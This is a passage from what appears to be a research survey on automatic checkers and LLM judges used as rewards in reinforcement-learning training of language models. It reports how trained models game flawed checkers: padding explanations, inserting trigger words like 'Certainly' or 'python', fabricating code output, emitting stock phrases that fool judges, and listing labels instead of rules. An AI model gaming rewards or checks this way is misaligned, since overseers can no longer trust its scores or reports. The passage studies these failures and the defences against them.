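| LLM extraction | Uses Claude Haiku to find the cited facts | 9% | 0.865 |

In the first run with the sufficiency checker, the checker's score on the 96 cases ended at 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations, which worked because a long enough list of facts always settles the decision. One late explanation cited eight facts, five of them irrelevant, and got full marks from the sufficiency checker but 0.55 from the exact one.

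The decision-only checker instead failed because nearly every attempt contained the right decision. The attempts in a group therefore usually earned the same reward, and 137 of the 150 steps gave no training signal.

Leaving out a rule did little harm to training, because GRPO depends on how attempts compare with each other, and a missing rule rarely changed which explanation was better. Outdated rules may still be unsafe for other uses, since deleting the most influential rule in one rule set changed 10% of all decisions.

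Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the sufficiency experiment ten times with different software, models and settings. Every time, the true score ended below that of a model trained with the exact reward, but the gap was only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. Three of the ten gaps were within two standard errors of zero. The direction of the effect is well supported, but its size is uncertain, and all the models had about 4 billion parameters.

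Even the exact reward relies on a program that extracts the cited facts by matching phrases. Another language model audited this program, but no person did. When Arunkumar and colleagues adapted 14 published rule sets, they also had to replace some calculations with ready-made facts. For example, a streaming service's ban on children watching at night used a yes-or-no fact called "is_bedtime", so somebody has to work out the local time before the check runs.

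### Checking ordinary responses

*CAPE* (Ball, 2025) describes a system from the company Superficial Labs in which a second model converts each unstructured response into a structured record of its claims, citations, calculations and tool calls. Short rules then run on this record. One rule requires the number sent to a calculator to equal the number just computed, so 7.1 fails if the result was 7.095.

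Unlike RLVR, which uses the verdicts as rewards for reinforcement learning, CAPE corrects each response that breaks a rule, checks it again and trains the model to imitate the corrected version. Averaged over arithmetic, code safety and citations, models trained this way broke the rules in 2.5% of responses when Claude Opus 4.5 did the extraction and 5.6% when a smaller Llama model did. The rules were the same, which suggests that extraction is a main source of the remaining errors. The rate was 6.2% with RLVR and 13.1% with training on human preferences. These are a company's results for its own method, measured against its own rules.

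Ball argues that many requirements seem subjective only because nobody has specified the context. Five annotators agreed on 63% of responses when asked "Is this good medical advice?", and on 85% when asked whether the response recommended only drugs on the hospital's approved list and flagged reasons to avoid them. Agreement reached 99% when they ran a coded rule and reported its result, but people running the same program should agree even if the rule is wrong. A drug on the approved list can also be wrong for the patient.

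Training with coded rules alone barely improved the models' reasoning, raising their score for sound arguments from 0.54 to 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding trained judges raised the score to 0.83, though similar judges also did the scoring.

### What rubrics and judges add

A rubric is a written list of grading criteria, which an LLM judge usually applies. For a medical answer, it might include "tells the patient when to seek urgent care". The judge can recognise many wordings of this advice that a keyword search would miss.

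The best argument for judges is that they can grade answers that rules can't check. Ball cites an analysis in which rules could check the answers to only 60% of mathematical problems and 45% of complex questions from several fields. Without judges, trainers would have to leave out the remaining questions or rewrite them as narrower ones. For qualities such as clarity or tact, the practical alternatives to judges are human graders, who are slow and often disagree, and reward models trained on their preferences.

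Judges make many more errors than good coded checks. Gupta and Joshi collected these rates from several studies:

| Checker | Task | Wrong results accepted | Right results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems | 0% | 10.4% |
| LLM judge | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| Weak LLM judge | Medical rubrics | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Weak LLM judge | Science rubrics | 19.8% | 4.4% |
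| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | Answers with artificial errors | 2.0% | 39.2% |

The rubric rates use a panel of stronger models as the standard, so they would miss errors that the whole panel shares. The last row shows that learned graders don't always lean towards accepting.

At the MATH-500 rates, a judge would be a poor checker for hard tasks. If 5% of 1,000 attempts are right, the judge would accept about 42 right attempts and 319 wrong ones, so about 88% of the rewarded attempts would be wrong.

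Some false positives are also easy to trigger. Gupta and Joshi describe tests in which the response was only a punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase. As judges, GPT-4o accepted an average of 14.6% of these responses and Llama-3-70B accepted an average of 80.6%. Newer judges may do better, but larger ones did not reliably make fewer of these errors. Training against a judge with such weaknesses can collapse.

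Judges make similar mistakes, so using several helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent. In one study, nine leading models together provided about as much information as two independent votes. On the harder half of a set of disputed rubric items, the accuracy of 18 judges ranged from 56% to 85%, where guessing would score 50%.

A better judge can't make up for a bad rubric. If a medical rubric omits drug interactions, an answer that ignores them can still get full marks, however accurately the judge applies the rubric. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which models scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, when trained with rubrics written with a reference answer, and 32.0 when the rubrics were written without one.

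### Combining code and judges

Many tasks have some requirements that code can check and others that need a judge. The simplest combined reward is

$$r = h \times j$$

where h is 1 if the response passes every coded check and 0 otherwise, and j is the judge's score between 0 and 1. For a reply to the boots customer, the code might check the refund amount and the length, while the judge grades courtesy. A charming reply that promises the wrong amount earns nothing. If the reward were the average of h and j, the same reply could earn 0.5.

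This judge can't approve a response that the code has rejected, unlike the model in the mixed answer checkers for mathematics. It can still wrongly approve responses that pass the code, and these mistakes will make up a larger share of the errors as the model being trained learns to satisfy the coded checks.

CAPE also supports training in two stages, first on coded rules and then on preferences. The second stage raised the model's win rate in comparisons from 56.1% to 63.7%, while rule violations rose only from 2.5% to 2.9%.

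A designer can also limit the judge to extracting facts. For the boots, the shop could define use as wearing them outdoors. The judge would report only whether the message mentions outdoor wear, and code would apply the 30-day limit and make the decision. In the access-rule experiment, Claude Haiku similarly identified only the cited facts, and code computed the score. The single run with this setup ended level with the runs that used the exact reward. The judge could still misread a message, but an auditor can check one reported fact against the text more easily than an overall grade.

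## What checker errors do to training

Two checkers with the same error rate can affect training very differently. Random mistakes mostly slow the policy's learning, but training can stall or even destroy abilities the policy already had if the mistakes follow a pattern it can reproduce.

### How random errors weaken the signal

Let r* be the reward a perfect checker would give, 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one. A real checker has a false positive rate a and a false negative rate b, so on average a wrong attempt earns a and a right one earns 1 − b. One formula covers both cases:

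$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*] = a + (1 - a - b)\, r^*$$

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which cancels the constant a at the front, leaving the true reward multiplied by J = 1 − a − b. For a = 0.05 and b = 0.2, J is 0.75. A perfect checker has a J of 1, and one that accepts right and wrong attempts equally often has a J of 0. If J is negative, the checker accepts wrong attempts more often than right ones, and training makes right answers less likely.

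GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, so the average advantage of right attempts exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ. The table shows this for a group of eight attempts, two of them right:

| Checker's verdicts | Advantage of the two right attempts | Advantage of the six wrong attempts | Difference between the averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 1.73 each | −0.58 each | 2.31 |
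| One wrong attempt accepted | 1.29 each | 1.29 for one, −0.77 for five | 1.72 |
| One right attempt rejected | 2.65 and −0.38 | −0.38 each | 1.51 |

In the second row, the right attempts are reinforced less because passing is more common. If the error was random, the next false positive will probably reward a different mistake. Any particular mistake then fails more often than it passes, and over many groups training still favours right attempts.

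Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this means for a whole training run. Let p be the probability that the policy's attempt at a task is wrong. In the simplest version of their model, p changes over time t at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive, so J alone determines the direction. If J is above 0, p falls towards 0, however noisy the checker is, and the noise affects only how long this takes. If J is below 0, p rises towards 1.

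Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,000 Python problems and flipping the tests' verdicts at random. The model solved about 12.8% of held-out problems at the first attempt before training. After 1,410 steps, it solved:

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
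| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of learning matches the prediction at every value of J. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would eventually catch up, and they left out the usual penalty for drifting from a reference model. With that penalty, the theory predicts that the policy settles at a point that depends on J, so longer training would not close the gap.

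False positives did more damage than false negatives at the same J, and the GRPO formula suggests why. When most attempts are wrong, false positives add undeserved passes to the group, so a right attempt stands out less. On a problem where 12.8% of attempts are right, the average difference in advantage between right and wrong attempts in groups of eight is 0.75 with only the false negatives and 0.60 with only the false positives.

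J doesn't explain every result with random errors. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi report, a Qwen model's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% when the rewards on 40% of the questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% without flips. But a Llama model collapsed when only 30% were flipped, although J was 0.4, a value at which the theory predicts only slower learning.

### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

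The formula for J assumes that the chance of a checker error depends only on whether the attempt is correct. Often that chance also depends on a feature of the attempt, such as a word or a format, that the policy can learn to include or avoid.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two situations on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, generated with Reasoning Gym. A program can check these exactly, so the researchers could add one flaw at a time and still measure true accuracy. They trained two models for 500 steps against each version of the checker:

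| Flaw added to the exact checker | Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | OLMo3, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common LaTeX marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
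| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, the models scored 20.6% and 16.2%. Random errors mostly delayed learning, though OLMo was still well behind when half of its correct answers went unrewarded.

The 10% tolerance stopped progress early. By about step 50, nearly every attempt was close enough to pass, so GRPO had almost no signal. Training against "Certainly" stalled in the same way. The models put the word in front of mostly correct working, which did no harm in itself but removed the incentive to improve.

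The "python" trigger made the models worse than they were at the start. They learned to write Python-like code and, with no way to run it, made up its output. In one example, the model reported −33.054 for a sum whose answer is 79.637. The checker in this run never rejected a right answer, so b was 0 and J could not fall below 0. The theory of random errors would therefore rule out a collapse, but it fails here because the checker rewarded a way of working that usually gives wrong answers.

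To find out which triggers do the most damage, Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo against about 60 trigger phrases, one per run. The result depended largely on how often the untrained model wrote the phrase and whether attempts containing it tended to be right. They measured the latter as the average advantage those attempts would receive from an exact checker.

| Phrase that the checker always accepts | Share of attempts containing it before training | Their average true advantage | Accuracy after training |
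|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The phrase "reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the model learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" was about as strongly associated with wrong answers, but it was rarer, and the model stopped using it before the undeserved rewards could reinforce it.

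The same flaw can be harmless to a different policy. A Qwen model already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python" during training, so the checker's false positive rate on its answers stayed at zero and it learned almost as if the checker were exact.

A checker's error rate before training is therefore a poor predictor of how much its errors will harm training. When Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, the checker began with fewer false positives than the two-sided version but gave worse results, apparently because it trained the models to skew their answers high or low. When the "python" trigger worked only half the time, the models did not exploit it. A wrong attempt with the trigger earned an average reward of 0.5 and a right one earned 1, so training still favoured right answers.

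Policies also learn to avoid false negatives. One checker rejected every answer in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo inserted repeated words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both models then learned the arithmetic, after a delay.

### Why leaky tests did little harm

The false positives of a real test suite also follow a pattern, because the same wrong program passes every time. Yet the weak tests in Zhang's experiment, taken from the MBPP set of Python exercises, raised the training reward by 8.37 points without measurably harming accuracy on new exercises. Zhang's preregistered main analysis counted a loss of 1.5 points or more as harm, and the upper confidence bound on the loss was 0.75 points.

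About 8.8% of the rewarded programs failed the larger test set. Zhang audited all 2,821 failures and judged 48% of them to be actually wrong. Most of the others failed because of faults in the larger test set or because they ran out of time. About 4% of all rewards therefore went to wrong programs.

These errors did not spread, probably because each was useful on only one exercise, whereas the word "python" worked on every sum. Zhang found that the untrained models already made most of the same mistakes. The 55 wrong programs on the most affected exercise were all different, so the policy was not repeating one trick. These errors also did not increase in 800-step runs with two other models, though the test could have missed a moderate rise in one of them.

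This makes the three studies compatible. MBPP's tests accept correct programs much more often than wrong ones, so J is positive and Rad and colleagues' theory predicts learning. The theory predicts collapse only when J is negative, but Egashira and colleagues show that a policy can also collapse when it finds one trigger that works everywhere. This explanation is an inference, since the studies used different tasks and models.

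Errors tied to single tasks can still do harm. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Zhu and Kang replaced correct answer keys with the model's own wrong answers, so that training rewarded mistakes the model was already inclined to make. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

### An exact checker and a judge that policies exploited

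A checker can apply its test correctly and still reward a shortcut that works on every task. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) studied tasks in which a model sees labelled examples and must state the logical rule behind the labels. The checker tested only whether the stated rule gave the right labels. Suppose objects A, C and D are labelled "yes" because they are red. The answer "red objects are yes" passes, but so does "A, C and D are yes", which lists the labels without finding a rule.

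Models trained with RLVR, including GPT-5, listed objects by name instead of giving a general rule, while GPT-4o and other models without such training did not. According to Gupta and Joshi, one model used this shortcut on up to 74% of the hard tasks. These models differ in many other ways, but controlled training runs suggested that the checker was the cause. Training with the label test alone produced the shortcut, and the reward and the true score diverged from about step 250. The shortcut did not appear when the checker also required the rule to work on a logically identical version of the task. For example, if that version renames the objects, a rule about red objects still works, but a list of names doesn't.

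An LLM judge has more errors that a policy can exploit. For example, some judges accept stock opening phrases as answers. In one training run that Gupta and Joshi describe, about 94% of the policy's outputs became one such phrase. In another experiment, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty responses. All ten runs used the same judge and tasks, so whether a policy learns to exploit such an error can depend partly on chance.

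Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error. Whether the policy finds an error depends partly on what it already tends to write. The amount of damage that follows depends partly on how long training lasts and how much reward the policy can get without exploiting errors.

### Correcting for known error rates

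If a trainer knows a and b, a simple change to the reward makes it right on average:

$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - a}{1 - a - b}$$

If a checker accepts 5% of wrong attempts (a = 0.05) and rejects 20% of right ones (b = 0.2), the corrected reward is 1.27 for an accepted attempt and −0.07 for a rejected one. Right attempts then earn 1 on average, and wrong ones earn 0. The correction divides by J = 1 − a − b, so it magnifies chance fluctuations in the rewards as J approaches 0.

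GRPO would undo this change, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages for r̂ as for r. Trainers therefore have to apply the correction after that step. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) develops a correction of this kind and a second one that needs only the false negative rate. The second was more stable under heavy noise. The trainer can estimate the false negative rate during training by having a small model recheck about a tenth of the rejected answers.

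Gupta and Joshi report that the second method raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the researchers added false negatives tied to answer format. With real checkers, the gains were 1.2 to 2.8 points. No one in their survey had tested either correction on errors that a policy can exploit, and there is little reason to expect either to work. An attempt containing "python" passes every time, whatever the average false positive rate, so it would still earn the full 1.27.

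### A second checker for rejected answers

Sending rejected answers to a second checker, as the mixed answer checkers for mathematics do, recovers right answers that the first one missed, but it can make the combined checker worse if the second accepts too many wrong answers. Suppose a rule-based checker rejects 10% of right answers and accepts no wrong ones, so J is 0.90. A model then rechecks the rejected answers and recovers 80% of the right ones. If the model also accepts 5% of the wrong answers, J rises to 0.93, but if it accepts 20%, J falls to 0.78.

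The new errors may also be easier to exploit than the old ones. In one project that Gupta and Joshi cite, retraining judges on the texts that had fooled them prevented all eight collapses caused by false positives, but a new search found other texts that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

### Fuzzing a checker before training

Software engineers look for bugs by feeding a program large numbers of awkward inputs, which they call fuzzing. Ray applied this to checkers, in four steps:

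1. A program generates wrong responses of many kinds, such as a right number in the working followed by a wrong final answer.
2. The checker and a stricter reference version both grade them.
3. The designer looks at every response that the checker accepts and the reference rejects, and fixes the cause.
4. The program generates new variations, and the designer tests again.

Ray started with checkers that contained deliberate bugs. The mathematics checker accepted 83% of wrong responses because it took the first number it found as the answer. Requiring a marked final answer cut this to 23%, and comparing numbers more strictly cut it to zero. Five fixes to a checker for tool calls cut its rate from 87% to zero. Before the fixes, a simple search using only the rewards found an exploit in the mathematics checker within two tries in 94 of 100 trials.

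The search chose from a fixed set of prepared responses, and Ray did not train a language model, so these numbers don't show how quickly a real policy would find the bugs. Fuzzing would have caught the "python" flaw only if someone had thought to include that word.

### Auditing the policy's own attempts

A model's real attempts reveal checker errors that a designer would not think of. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per exercise from the model and counted the ones that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. This count predicted well which exercises would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80 (1 would be a perfect match). Repairing the tests of the 18 worst of the 250 exercises would have removed about half of the false positives.

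An audit like this needs a better checker to compare against. A small sample can easily miss a rare trigger that training would later make common, so trainers have to repeat the audit as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a run with a weak judge of medical answers, in which the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65%. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, and tracking a trusted score alongside the reward.

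### Occasional use of a trusted check

An exact check that is impractical to run on every attempt can still be useful for part of the training. Egashira and colleagues used the exact checker on some steps and a flawed one on the rest. For the flaws that had stalled training, using the exact checker on one step in ten recovered most of the lost progress. With the "python" flaw, training still collapsed at that rate, and preventing the collapse required the exact checker on every second step.

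The models usually kept using the trigger but also included correct working. The flawed checker then accepted everything and so gave no training signal, which meant the models learned only from the exact steps.

If the trusted check costs 20 times as much as the flawed one, using it on every tenth step makes checking 2.9 times as expensive overall, and using it on every second step makes it 10.5 times as expensive. This may be affordable if the trusted check is a larger test suite, but probably not if it relies on human experts.

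### The models and tasks behind these findings

Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Most tasks were mathematical, few models had more than 32 billion parameters, and several main results came from a single run.

The reliance on Qwen matters because its models can improve for reasons unrelated to the checker. In one study, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. In theory, random rewards should produce no improvement, since J is 0. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse with random rewards. One explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the benchmark. Given the first 60% of each problem, it completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Other researchers attribute the gains to details of the training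 algorithm, and the question remains open.

Zhang used three model families and Egashira and colleagues used OLMo, which makes their findings less dependent on Qwen, but short exercises and decimal sums are far simpler than a software agent's work. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of checkers for such agents. Experiments on repository tasks by Snowflake and by Zhang, Xu and colleagues have begun to fill that gap. Defences against exploitable errors are also largely untested. Only seven of the surveyed studies tried one during training, each on one task or a few models.

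## How much work checkers reach, and whether training carries over to the rest

Most checkable tasks come from mathematics, code and puzzles, which are a small part of what people do at work. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) comes closest to measuring the rest. Its RL Feasibility Index ranks US occupations by how easily reinforcement learning could train a model to do their tasks.

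### The RL Feasibility Index

The index uses O*NET, a US government database that divides 894 occupations into 17,951 tasks. A language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, first decides whether a task requires a physical body. If it does, the task scores zero. If not, the model rates it from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions, and the average rating S̄ gives the task's score:

$$RL = \frac{\bar{S} - 1}{9} \times 100$$

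The model returned valid scores for 17,893 tasks. Of these, 43.9% required a body and scored zero. The other 10,045 averaged 52.0.

| Dimension | What a rating of 10 means | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | A program can decide whether the result is right | 5.2 |
| Simulability | The setting is digital and very cheap to copy | 5.6 |
| Observability | All the relevant information is in digital form | 5.8 |
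| Variability | Every instance has the same structure | 4.4 |
| Decision depth | The task takes a single step | 5.4 |
| Feedback | Every step gets an immediate, specific signal | 5.9 |
| Tool access | The work is text or code, or runs through a machine interface | 6.6 |
| Output | The result can be graded without seeing how it was made | 6.6 |

Verification has the second-lowest average. On the index's own scale, a rating of 5.2 is about 47 out of 100.

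An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by importance. Data entry keyers score highest (76.1), followed by proofreaders (75.5) and payroll clerks (75.2). Tax preparers score 70.9. Forty-seven occupations, including dishwashers, stonemasons and housekeeping cleaners, score zero because all their tasks require a body.

A score of 52 doesn't mean that sound checkers reach 52% of desk work, because the scoring instructions also give credit for rubrics, LLM judges and methods that might plausibly exist within five years. All eight dimensions also count equally, so a task rated 1 for verification and 8 for everything else would score 68. Such tasks are probably rare, because verification ratings mostly rise and fall with the others. Mental health counselors score several points above the median occupation, although Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink use psychotherapy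 outcomes as their example of contested judgement. This must be partly because physical work pulls the median down.

The percentages also count tasks, not hours of work. Two other language models ranked the occupations almost identically, with correlations of about 0.97, but one of them gave the non-physical tasks an average of 59.6 instead of 52. Agreement between models can't rule out mistakes they share, and Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink have not yet compared the scores with actual automation.

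The index is more informative about which desk jobs are hard to train for. An earlier index by Eloundou and colleagues measures whether a language model can halve the time a task takes. Across all tasks, the two indices correlate at 0.91, but much of that agreement comes from physical work, which scores low on both. For non-physical tasks alone, the correlation is 0.38. A model can speed up the work of writers, editors and physicists, for example, but their results are hard to verify or simulate.

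### Work that people can afford to check

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, use a quantity with a similar name, the "verifiable share". It is the share of AI agents' work that people can afford to check. In their economic model, computing power and accumulated knowledge keep making tasks cheaper to automate, while the cost of checking depends on human time and experience. The two costs divide work into four zones:

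| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Hard to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

The verifiable share describes AI systems in use, whereas RLVR needs checks that a program can run during training. Some tasks are easy to check in only one of these settings. A customer can see in a second whether a generated picture of a kettle looks right, but no simple program can. Catalini and colleagues think that quick human checks explain why people first adopted AI widely for chat, images and short code. Conversely, an answer key makes it easy to check answers to old problems in training, but a user with a new question may need hours to check the answer.

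Better automatic checkers can widen the gap between how much work agents do and how much people have time to check, because they can produce more capable agents that do more work. Catalini and colleagues predict that this gap will grow, based on a model rather than measurements.

### Training on mathematics alone

Trainers would not need a checker for every kind of task if skills learned on checkable tasks carried over to the others. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* by training two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base only on mathematics. One copy learned through reinforcement learning (GRPO) with an answer key, and the other learned to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions to the same problems.

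| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | After RLVR | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 13.0% | 55.7% | 52.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7% | 40.6% | 21.9% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.6% | 57.7% | 55.9% |
| ACPBench | Planning | 10.7% | 65.4% | 68.6% |
| HeadQA | Medical knowledge | 37.6% | 40.2% | 34.8% |
| IFEval | Following format instructions | 69.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
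| CoQA | Questions in conversation | 10.0% | 28.2% | 1.7% |

RLVR improved every score, while imitation lowered several. Huan and colleagues found a similar difference between the two methods when they audited more than 20 published models. In most of those models, gains in mathematics had not carried over to other fields.

Some of these gains may have little to do with reasoning. The planning score rose by more than 50 points under both methods, which suggests that the original model often failed to give its answer in the expected form. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes this effect in a model trained to find counterexamples to theorems. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 13% to 55% after imitation and to 65% after RLVR. The starting score was low largely because the model did not follow the answer template, which it learned to do during imitation.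 The 10-point gain from RLVR is therefore better evidence of transfer than the earlier 42-point gain.

Whether training carries over also depends on the model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model improved while the other got worse. The Gemma model had already learned to follow instructions, so it may have had less to gain from learning how to present an answer.

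Cheng, Huang and colleagues explain such differences with a simplified theory in which a model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Let π₀ be the original model's probability of picking a strategy on a new task, S the set of strategies that the training tasks favour most, and M the set that works on the new task. If the model carries out strategies without mistakes, its chance of success after long training is

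$$P = \frac{\pi_0(S \cap M)}{\pi_0(S)}$$

Suppose the original model uses algebra 50% of the time, tries cases 30% of the time and works backwards 20% of the time, and that training eliminates working backwards but keeps the ratio between the other two. On a new task where only trying cases works, the model's success rate rises from 30% to 37.5% (0.3/0.8). On a task where only working backwards works, it falls from 20% to zero.

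The Qwen model's responses partly fit this account. Across 240 questions, it used an average of 3.24 strategies per question before training and 2.66 after. But 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that had not appeared in the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. Those strategies could be new, or the original model could have used them if given more attempts.

### Domains that need their own tasks

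Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 tasks from one of six domains at a time. The models improved at mathematics, code and science even when the training tasks came from another domain. They improved substantially at logic puzzles, questions about tables and "simulation" (predicting what a program does without running it) only when trained on tasks of the same kind.

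Training on other domains improved scores more on easy benchmarks than on hard ones. Training on harder problems could also limit the gains to fewer tasks. The 7-billion-parameter model scored higher on AIME 2024 after training on difficult mathematics than after training on a mixture (21.7% versus 15.8%), but lower on HumanEval (73.1% versus 82.3%).

Training on all six domains together worked about as well in each domain as training on that domain alone. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model scored 39.4% on zebra puzzles, which ask who lives in which house given a list of clues. Three similar models trained mainly on mathematics or science scored 1% or less. The six-domain model had practised zebra puzzles, so its higher score shows the value of direct training. On two benchmarks outside the six domains, IFEval and LiveBench, the 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than the best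 of the other three. The 32-billion-parameter version matched the best competing model on IFEval and scored 5.5 points higher on LiveBench.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, found a similar pattern with Qwen3-4B-Base, which they trained on 5,000 tasks from one domain at a time:

| Training tasks | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Science (GPQA) | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
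| At the start of training | 36–42% | 8–11% | 20–22% | 2–3% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 19.6% | 30.3% | 5.9% |
| Science | 62.6% | 36.9% | 25.9% | 3.9% |
| Logic | 60.6% | 21.5% | 97.7% | 6.2% |
| Puzzles | 58.4% | 29.2% | 32.9% | 29.0% |

The 9-point rise in the science column is poor evidence that mathematics training taught the model any science. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The model started at 10%, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer, and it still scored below guessing after the training.

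Both teams suspect that models improve at mathematics with almost any further training because the text they first learned from contained so much of it. Logic puzzles are just as easy to check but rarer in that text. This explanation is plausible, but neither team tested it by varying the text.

The order of training matters too. When Yang and colleagues trained on science and then mathematics, the science score fell from 38.3% to 25.4%. It reached 40.8% in the opposite order. Mixing the subjects gave 80.4% in mathematics, 40.0% in science and 95.4% in logic, without a large loss in any of them.

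### From checkable answers to open-ended requests

Checkers are least able to cover requests with no single right answer, such as "help me word this letter". In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared training Qwen3-4B-Base with and without checkers, using the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts per run. A language model judged the responses on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which consist of open-ended requests.

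| Training | MATH-500 | HumanEval | GPQA | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 43.4% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, with a rule-based checker | 79.8% | 82.9% | 43.4% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Questions from many subjects, with a model that compares answers | 77.6% | 84.2% | 38.9% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Chat, with a reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 49.0% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

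Mathematics training helped considerably with open-ended requests, but chat training helped far more. Adding more checkable questions didn't close the gap. General-Reasoner-4B trained on 46 times as many questions, across many subjects, and scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval.

Chat training also raised the programming score by about 24 points, as much as mathematics training did, although its reward model was never given a right answer. The improvement in programming therefore can't be credited to the checker. Only 1.8% of the original model's responses on MATH-500 had correct reasoning in the wrong format, so better formatting doesn't explain the mathematics result.

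A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave lower scores but ranked the models in the same order. But both judges and the reward model are language models, so shared biases could explain some of chat training's lead. Yin and colleagues also combined the methods, training a model on mathematics first and chat second. It scored 83.2% on MATH-500 and 80.3% on Arena-Hard.

### Agents and long tasks

Training can fail to carry over even within one field. In *Hybrid-Gym* (2026), training on short stand-alone programs did little to help coding agents fix issues in real repositories. Training them to write documentation for a repository helped more, probably because it also required them to explore a large project.

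Results were better in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), where training and testing matched more closely. Reinforcement learning on 1,700 coding tasks raised the scores of Kimi K2.7 Code, a model from Moonshot AI, by 4.7 to 20 points on six outside benchmarks, though all six also test coding. The gains were also statistically significant on the benchmarks released after the training tasks were collected, so they can't be explained by the model having already seen those benchmarks.

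*Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) reports that training on office work carried over to software engineering. The 363 training tasks involved office work such as editing spreadsheets, calendars and files, and none involved software engineering. Python programs graded the final state of each task. The two fields differ in tools and subject matter, but both require an agent to keep track of a long task.

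Games and visual puzzles gave more mixed results in *Gym-V* (2026). Training on logic tasks raised scores on its "cognition" tasks by 11 points, but the gain in the other direction was only 5.8 points. Training on some tasks lowered scores on others, because the model had learned a default strategy that was wrong for the new task. Games with many turns showed the least transfer.

### General skill or uneven ability

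The best evidence that checkable tasks build general skill is that training in one field can improve performance in another with different content. Training on office work improved software engineering, and training on ReSyn's generated puzzles improved mathematics scores. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that mathematics training raised Qwen's single-attempt success rate on the BoxNet task from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. If training had only made the model more consistent on problems it could already solve, that share should have risen much less. If checkable tasks do build general skill, trainers need enough variety to teach habits such as planning and checking one's work, but can leave many kinds of task without a checker.

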